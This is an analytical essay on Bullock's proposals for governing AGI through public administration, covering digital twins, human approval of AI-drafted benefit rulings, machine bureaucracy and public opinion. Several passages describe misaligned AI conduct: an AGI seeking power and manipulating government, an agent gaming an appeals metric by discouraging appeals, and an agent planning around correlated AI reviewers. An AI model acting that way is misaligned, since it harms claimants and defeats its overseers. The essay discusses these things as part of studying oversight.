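The paper's most speculative proposal is to use digital twins for democratic input. A digital twin here is an AI model of one citizen that can vote or comment on policy for that person. Researchers have so far built crude versions from a few demographic traits and some choices between pairs of policies. Bullock and colleagues imagine a model with a long memory that has talked with the citizen at length. They think it would be reasonable to let the model act when the citizen lacked time or knowledge, if it represented that person's interests correctly in 99% of cases. An AGI system could draft proposals and collect the twins' reactions, and elected representatives might end up overseeing the system instead of representing constituents.

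Whether 99% accuracy is enough depends on whose twins make the errors. Suppose a million twins vote on a measure that 502,000 citizens support and 498,000 oppose. If 1% of the twins on each side vote wrongly, the errors nearly cancel and the measure still passes. If all 10,000 errors come from supporters' twins, it fails by 16,000 votes. Twins that run on the same model could easily err in the same direction.

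The three authors raise concerns about alignment, accuracy and dignity, and they ask whether people who delegate their political voice to a digital twin also give up a chance to take part in a shared project. They probably do, because people change their minds when they argue with each other, and a twin reflects only its owner's past views.

### Misalignment and the proposed remedies

Most of the benefits Bullock and his colleagues hope for depend on AGI doing what its operators want. They say that alignment is unsolved, and that agents working too fast for people to follow could do serious damage before anybody notices. In the extreme case, an AGI system would develop goals at odds with public welfare, seek power, and manipulate the machinery of government to keep and extend its influence. They discuss these risks mainly in about two paragraphs of the 40-page paper, then return to what people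 might do with an obedient system.

The discussion of alignment is surprisingly brief for Bullock, since he and Katzke had argued the previous June for reducing existential risk from AI almost to zero. The emphasis on political dangers is defensible, because they remain even if researchers solve alignment, and today's AI already shows signs of them. But the corridor describes a contest between state and society, and a misaligned AGI belongs to neither. Voting out a government would not help if its software had stopped obeying the people in office. The case for automation by default also depends on trustworthy agents, so alignment should have been central to the argument.

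The remedies mostly address the political dangers. Privacy technology would let an agency confirm one fact, such as whether Ana earned enough to qualify, without seeing the rest of her finances. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, would help officials check decisions. Hybrid institutions would combine AI's processing power with human judgement and accountability. The three authors also want "anticipatory governance", or testing institutions against possible failures in advance through forecasting, local trials and the kind of scenario planning Bullock had done at Convergence.

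A government sliding towards despotism will not install privacy technology that prevents surveillance, so the technology has to be in place beforehand, with courts willing to defend it. The three authors admit that interpretability is immature and that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. People in the hybrid institution would therefore have to do most of the oversight.

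### Can human approval mean anything?

In one of the paper's examples, several AI agents check regulations, case law and outside information in parallel, and a human administrator approves or rejects the result. Pasquale describes a similar system that Nevada has planned for unemployment appeals in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). An AI tool drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee signs or revises it. The state aimed to cut the process from three hours to five minutes.

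If three hours of a referee's time cost $200, five minutes cost about $5.60. A referee who properly worked through Ben's messages and his manager's answers would need much of the original time and money. Nearly all the saving comes from the referee doing less thinking. Experts also warned that a court could not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so an error that a hurried referee signed off on might stand.

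In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) saw reason to believe that letting people override an algorithm produces no better results than the algorithm alone. He asked how officials could tell whether an algorithm had given a factor too much weight if they did not know how much weight it had given.

Approving every case at machine speed is therefore likely to become a formality. Sampling is more promising. Officials could decide 1,000 of the 50,000 disputes without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the results. At $200 a case, this would cost $200,000, less than the roughly $280,000 for five-minute approval of all 50,000, and the office would learn far more about the system. Ho and colleagues even treat systematic evaluation as a requirement of due process. But sampling protects claimants as a group and does little for Ben unless his case is in the sample. It also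 comes too late if a system does something drastic between audits.

### The duty to give reasons

People also want to know why a decision went against them. Anastasopoulos considers it a core commitment of democratic administration that officials exercise discretion accountably and give reasons, and argues that tools based on statistical regularities can mishandle unusual cases and obscure who is responsible. The proposed alternative is a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials but does not replace them. Bell adds a legal objection. The US Supreme Court has held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another, but an agency that uses a predictive model may do this because the model finds its own correlations. Bell was writing before chatbots could produce a fluent justification for almost any decision. The greater danger now is that the stated reason will be plausible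 but unrelated to how the decision was made.

Pasquale would not accept even accurate machine-written reasons, except in simple, low-stakes matters. He thinks a legal decision should come from someone who has engaged with the case and can understand what a refusal would do to the claimant. He cites the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which judges held that a minister had to consider people's submissions himself and could not simply rely on a summary.

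However, human officials don't have a very good record either. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, stress that officials make errors simply because they are human. American auditors score unemployment decisions partly on the written explanation, and a state's performance is acceptable if 75% of its decisions pass. According to Ho and colleagues, states met that standard only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019.

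Bullock and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They reply that an organisation can answer for its AI agents much as it answers for its staff, and that outsiders might be able to inspect a model's decisions through interpretability or its step-by-step reasoning. They concede that nobody can punish an AI as one punishes a person, and that human judgement and accountability may be hard to replicate. If the technical work succeeds, this is a good answer to the worry that nobody can check the machine. It does not answer Pasquale, because he cares about who made the decision, and improving the machine cannot change who made it. A state that agrees with him will have to pay people to decide cases like Ben's even if they do it no better than AI.

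### Capabilities and state power in 2026

In early 2025, AI agents that complete varied, complex tasks on their own were still mostly hypothetical in government. Bullock and colleagues found mostly data processing and decision support in the US government's inventory of more than 1,000 AI uses, and described such agents as "missing". They nonetheless urged governments to prepare for near-AGI capabilities within a decade.

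METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the "time horizon". This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when the three authors revised their paper. It has since doubled every few months and is now many hours.

Nevada's three-hour rulings are well within that range. However, METR's tasks are largely about software and tend to have checkable answers, which Ben's case lacks. A benefits office also could not tolerate a system that failed half the time. METR's findings suggest there may be less than a decade to prepare, but they provide little evidence on whether AI can match people in contested judgements.

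A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests the idea of the corridor. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, where the government argued that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California sided with Anthropic on its claim that the government was retaliating for its speech, while a federal appeals court sided with the government over a parallel designation under a different law.

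The corridor framework supports two opposite readings of this dispute. A government that penalises a company for seeking limits on domestic surveillance seems to be moving towards the despotic Leviathan, but if a private company can decide how an elected government uses its most capable tools, that is a step towards the absent Leviathan. Bullock and colleagues count independent courts among the institutions that keep a society free, and courts did hear the company's complaints, though they reached different conclusions about the two designations. Neither ruling gave the public a say in what the limits should be. Congress could give the public that say by writing the limits into law instead of leaving them to contract negotiations between a company and the Pentagon.

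## Why Bullock wants public administration and political science to engage

If Congress enacted such limits, officials would have to enforce them on software that might understand the work better than they do. Bullock thinks scholars of politics and administration should already be preparing for this. His argument is scattered, mostly across journal pieces and LessWrong comments, and readers have to infer part of it.

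In 2024, Bullock and Yu-Che Chen, who studies digital government at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, wrote that very little research on AI in public administration, Bullock's own discipline, looked ahead. Most of it treated AI as a productivity tool, and researchers had long debated whether AI gave officials more or less discretion. Meanwhile, companies had begun trying out AI agents that could take on a role in an organisation. The criticism also applies to much of Bullock's early work.

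Bullock is less direct about the shortage of research on governing AGI. In a LessWrong comment, he called the academic study of governance a "relatively small field", but he meant governance in general. The claim that AGI governance in particular is under-researched is an inference from the gap he and Chen described. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* identifies the same gap, describing governments' methods and motives for controlling AGI as underexplored.

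The last premise comes from his first LessWrong post, in 2021. Governments have always used bureaucracy to get useful work out of large numbers of intelligent, partly selfish and poorly informed people. Bullock claimed that an ideal bureaucracy has an "unparalleled ability" to direct intelligent agents towards common goals. If AI takes the form of many such agents, people who study bureaucrats would already have relevant knowledge.

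### Weber, Simon and Ostrom

Max Weber's hierarchy depends on a trained official, the *Beamte*. Bullock proposed a "machine beamte" under similar controls. Developers would train and certify it for one office and give it incentives to act on that training. Only a higher authority could promote it to a more influential post. Because the duties belong to the office, the organisation could replace any one agent and carry on. Bullock thought this arrangement could, at least in theory, control groups of arbitrarily intelligent machines.

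Bullock also noted that Weber called bureaucracy an instrument of precision that any dominating interest can use. He compared this to the orthogonality thesis, the idea in AI safety that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. A perfectly run machine bureaucracy could therefore serve a tyrant. In another comment, he said the question should often be which tasks to automate, not which roles, because people bring their humanity to a role. This reasoning counts against the machine *Beamte* because it fills a role.

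Herbert Simon's bounded rationality applies to the people in charge as much as to the machines. Suppose 200 AI agents each decide 50 cases a day. If one person can properly review 40 cases a day, reviewing them all would take 250 people. Simon thought complex systems often take the form of a hierarchy, which lets a supervisor look at a few things and leave the rest to others. The practical problem is choosing which 40 cases the supervisor should review.

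Bullock lists Elinor Ostrom with Weber and Simon but doesn't explain what she adds. She showed that communities can often manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, by making and enforcing their own rules. Her work probably matters most where many companies and states build AI and nobody governs them all. One of her lessons is that penalties should start small and grow with repeated offences. That suits a fishery, where the fish can recover from one oversized catch, but it suits lethal AI models badly, because people might not recover from a single violation. Bullock's 2023 defence of imperfect compliance has the same problem.

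Bullock also values the discipline's practice of separating micro, meso and macro levels, as he and his colleagues did with decisions, agencies and democratic control. An auditor who checked only individual decisions could find every one correct and miss that a single person could replace the software making them.

### The Robert Moses test

A LessWrong reader objected that bureaucracies are notorious for Goodhart effects, in which people pursue a measure of success at the expense of success itself. For example, a benefits office might reward an AI agent for having few decisions overturned on appeal. The agent could earn that reward by deciding cases well, or by writing refusals so discouraging that people like Ben never appeal. The reader cited Robert Moses as a human example. He rose through New York's bureaucracy, got a great deal built, and often helped affluent white residents at other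 people's expense. The reader suggested that any method for aligning AI should at least have been able to keep Moses in line.

Bullock agreed that bureaucracies had never fully controlled this problem, but replied that many of their failures come from poor information and communication, which AI might greatly improve. This is only a partial answer. Better information helps a supervisor catch an agent who games the rules, but it also helps the agent, and Moses had plenty of it.

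Bullock's proposal assumed slow progress in AI. When a reader said the real worry was superintelligent AI, Bullock conceded that it was not "yet clear" how bureaucratic structure would help. He added that the contributions he could see repeated arguments others had already made.

The concession was right, but the agent's greater intelligence is only part of the reason. A health minister can't check an epidemiologist's model either, but can rely on other epidemiologists who have different employers and careers and want to find mistakes. If three independent reviewers each catch 80% of improper decisions, only 0.8% get past all of them. If the reviewers are copies of one AI model with the same blind spots, up to 20% could get through. An agent that understood the reviewers well enough to plan around them could get even more past them. It also might not care about the salary or pension that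 keeps a human official obedient.

Another reader thought bureaucracies keep adding rules until nobody can change anything, and society eventually has to replace them. Bullock blamed the limits of human officials and suggested that AI agents could adapt through some kind of weighted voting. The reader answered that whether they could depends on how fast coordination work grows. Checking every pair among 100 rules for conflicts takes 4,950 checks, which is easy for a computer. Checking every combination takes about 10³⁰, and each new rule doubles the total, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more rules. Bullock had reason to take this seriously, because he had seen rules pile up in unemployment insurance.

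He later told a third reader that, to keep machine officials under control, people might deliberately deny them the flexibility that helps human organisations adapt. This is sensible, but it undercuts his answer about rules, because if the machines can't change the rules, slow and overworked people will have to.

### Building a field

Bullock's largest effort to bring the disciplines in is *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, a 50-chapter book he edited with six others, including the economist Anton Korinek and the political scientist Baobao Zhang. When only ten chapters were out, Bullock recommended it on LessWrong to people interested in ideal governance and offered to send the rest to anyone who commented. He admitted he was biased, but thought it contained the leading work on how governance could control AI and how AI could change governance. The book also covers more immediate topics,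 with one chapter on the use of AI to decide claims at the US Social Security Administration.

In their 2024 appeal, Bullock and Chen asked public administration scholars to work out what roles AI agents should have in public agencies, what motivations to give them, where they fit in a hierarchy, and how to hold them accountable. They also wanted new designs for organisations in which human and artificial bureaucrats work together. They worried that officials would gradually defer to AI agents and lose the ability to judge the agents' work independently.

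These are good questions for the discipline, and most of them matter whether or not AGI arrives. But none of them is about catastrophic risk. A scholar could answer them all without helping to work out how to stop a company from training a dangerous model, which was the subject of Bullock's work at Convergence.

Political scientists had already begun to study the people who would have to govern AI. Zhang, for instance, was one of the researchers who surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 about AI's future effects and how to regulate it (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*).

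### What the public wanted in 2023

Bullock also used his discipline's methods to study a question about AGI itself. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults, taken between May and July 2023. The sample was matched to the census on age, income, education and other traits. Most questions used a scale from 1 to 7.

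| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| AI may harm future generations | 5.07 |
| Trust in governments as part of the AI system | 3.09 |
| Trust in companies as part of the AI system | 3.42 |
| Support for regulation that slows AI development | 4.90 |
| Support for banning AGI smarter than humans | 4.66 |
| Support for a global ban on data centres able to train such AI | 4.64 |

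Average support for slowing or banning AI was less than one point above neutral, which is closer to mild than to "strong", the word Bullock and his four co-authors use. The average respondent still leaned towards banning smarter-than-human AI, even while slightly doubting that AI would cause extinction.

Perceived risk predicted these preferences best. Demographics and familiarity with AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support, but adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46%. Among otherwise similar people, those with risk scores one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points) scored about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and nearly a point higher on support for bans. People who trusted AI technology supported both policies less.

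Bullock and colleagues' finding that people who trust government more are more likely to favor regulation depends on how trust is measured and which people are compared. In the raw data, people who said they trusted governments were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust companies and AI. The relationship turns positive only when the analysis compares people with similar levels of those other kinds of trust, and it is small when the researchers use the single question about trust. Their main measure adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to confidence in state capacity. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result. They also acknowledge that the survey's focus on AI risks may have steered people's answers, and that the survey can't show cause and effect.

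More recent polls suggest a similar mixture of worry and distrust, though their questions differed too much to establish a trend. In October 2025, 48.6% of 2,519 adults surveyed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. But Fathom (2025) found that only 35% of the public trusted the federal government to govern AI well, compared with 50% for technology companies and 56% for independent experts. These figures support Bullock's case more than the regression does, because public administration scholars know a lot about how a distrusted agency can earn trust.

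### The charge of distraction

Some scholars think AGI is the wrong subject for Bullock's colleagues to study. *Artificial General Intelligence (2025)*, an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* from Georgia Tech's school of public policy, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence (2025)* gives reasons for such a view: the concept is ambiguous, its uses are vague and its expected date keeps moving, yet people invoke it to argue about rules today. At a 2023 Senate hearing, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned about the dangers of AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that it wasn't close.

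*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that two company essays on AGI, one of them by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, make the companies' authority over the future seem natural. Both essays acknowledge risks but present them as obstacles to overcome rather than reasons to stop. Neither mentions competitors, investors or revenue. On this view, a professor who helps government prepare for AGI may be helping to promote a company's account of the future.

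The objection about timing is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI agents now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. The objection about priorities doesn't depend on timing. Public administration is a small discipline, so studying artificial bureaucrats takes time away from current problems, such as a chatbot that already gives claimants wrong sums. Bullock's best defence is that the same research often helps with both current and future systems. Researchers who learn whether a hurried referee can catch an AI tool's mistakes in Ben's case also learn something about supervising more capable systems. This defence is much less persuasive for proposals such as digital twins, which don't help any current claimants.

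Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the contrary complaint that AI safety has too little contact with outsiders. It describes a community that trains its own researchers, publishes on its own forums and relies on a small circle of donors. (One of these, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) The article compares some research on scheming AI with work on ape language 50 years ago, when researchers who badly wanted a result were too ready to see it. But academics also stayed away from the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

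This supports Bullock's invitation, since outsiders could question assumptions that friends and colleagues share. The pace of AI development is a practical difficulty, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis announced the publication of their survey paper in May 2025, nearly two years after the last interviews. A discipline that works this slowly can study lasting features of institutions, but it will struggle to advise on a particular model.

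Some people who want more political thinking about AI don't want more bureaucracy. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) argues that AI governance needs checks and balances as robust as a constitution's, and that an agency with a veto over AI deployments isn't enough. He thinks bureaucracies are good at making sure nobody in particular is to blame, so nobody takes a stand. Bullock's work on administrative evil describes much the same danger, which makes his confidence in Weber's structure harder to share.

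### From the journals to Washington

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began from a premise close to Bullock's, that older institutions have useful lessons for AI. At its launch in March 2024, it proposed adapting rules from financial services, cybersecurity and nuclear energy, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024). ARI's *Team* page lists Bullock among the staff and assigns responsibility for policy positions to the leadership, which consists of the two co-founders.

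Those positions cover much more than AGI. Americans for Responsible Innovation works on companion chatbots, scams and national security, as well as the misuse and misalignment of powerful systems. According to Encode, another advocacy group, it also supported a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan not to back a ban on state AI laws. None of this shows what Bullock himself thinks about chatbots or state laws.

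Bullock gives his own clearest advice to policymakers in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, an article that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in early 2025. He compares democracy to a highwire walk between authoritarianism and anarchy, and says AGI could be a hurricane. He recommends much the same remedies as in his paper with Hammond and Krier, and wants an official to formally approve high-stakes outcomes.

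The article is more cautious than the academic paper it promotes, which favoured automation by default. In the article, Bullock warns against "handing over the keys to an autonomous digital bureaucracy". He names surveillance, a hollowed-out state and lost accountability as dangers, and does not mention the danger of an AI system with goals of its own. Legislators may find the dangers he names easier to act on, but they are not the ones that led him to consider a moratorium in 2024. He justifies his urgency by saying that industry experts expect AGI within several years, a kind of evidence that critics of AGI hype distrust.

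Bullock's most practical suggestion is that governments, from city councils to Congress, rehearse how they would govern if advanced AI were everywhere. An unemployment office could do this cheaply by planting errors in 100 AI-drafted rulings, giving its referees five minutes to review each one, and counting how many of the errors they catch.
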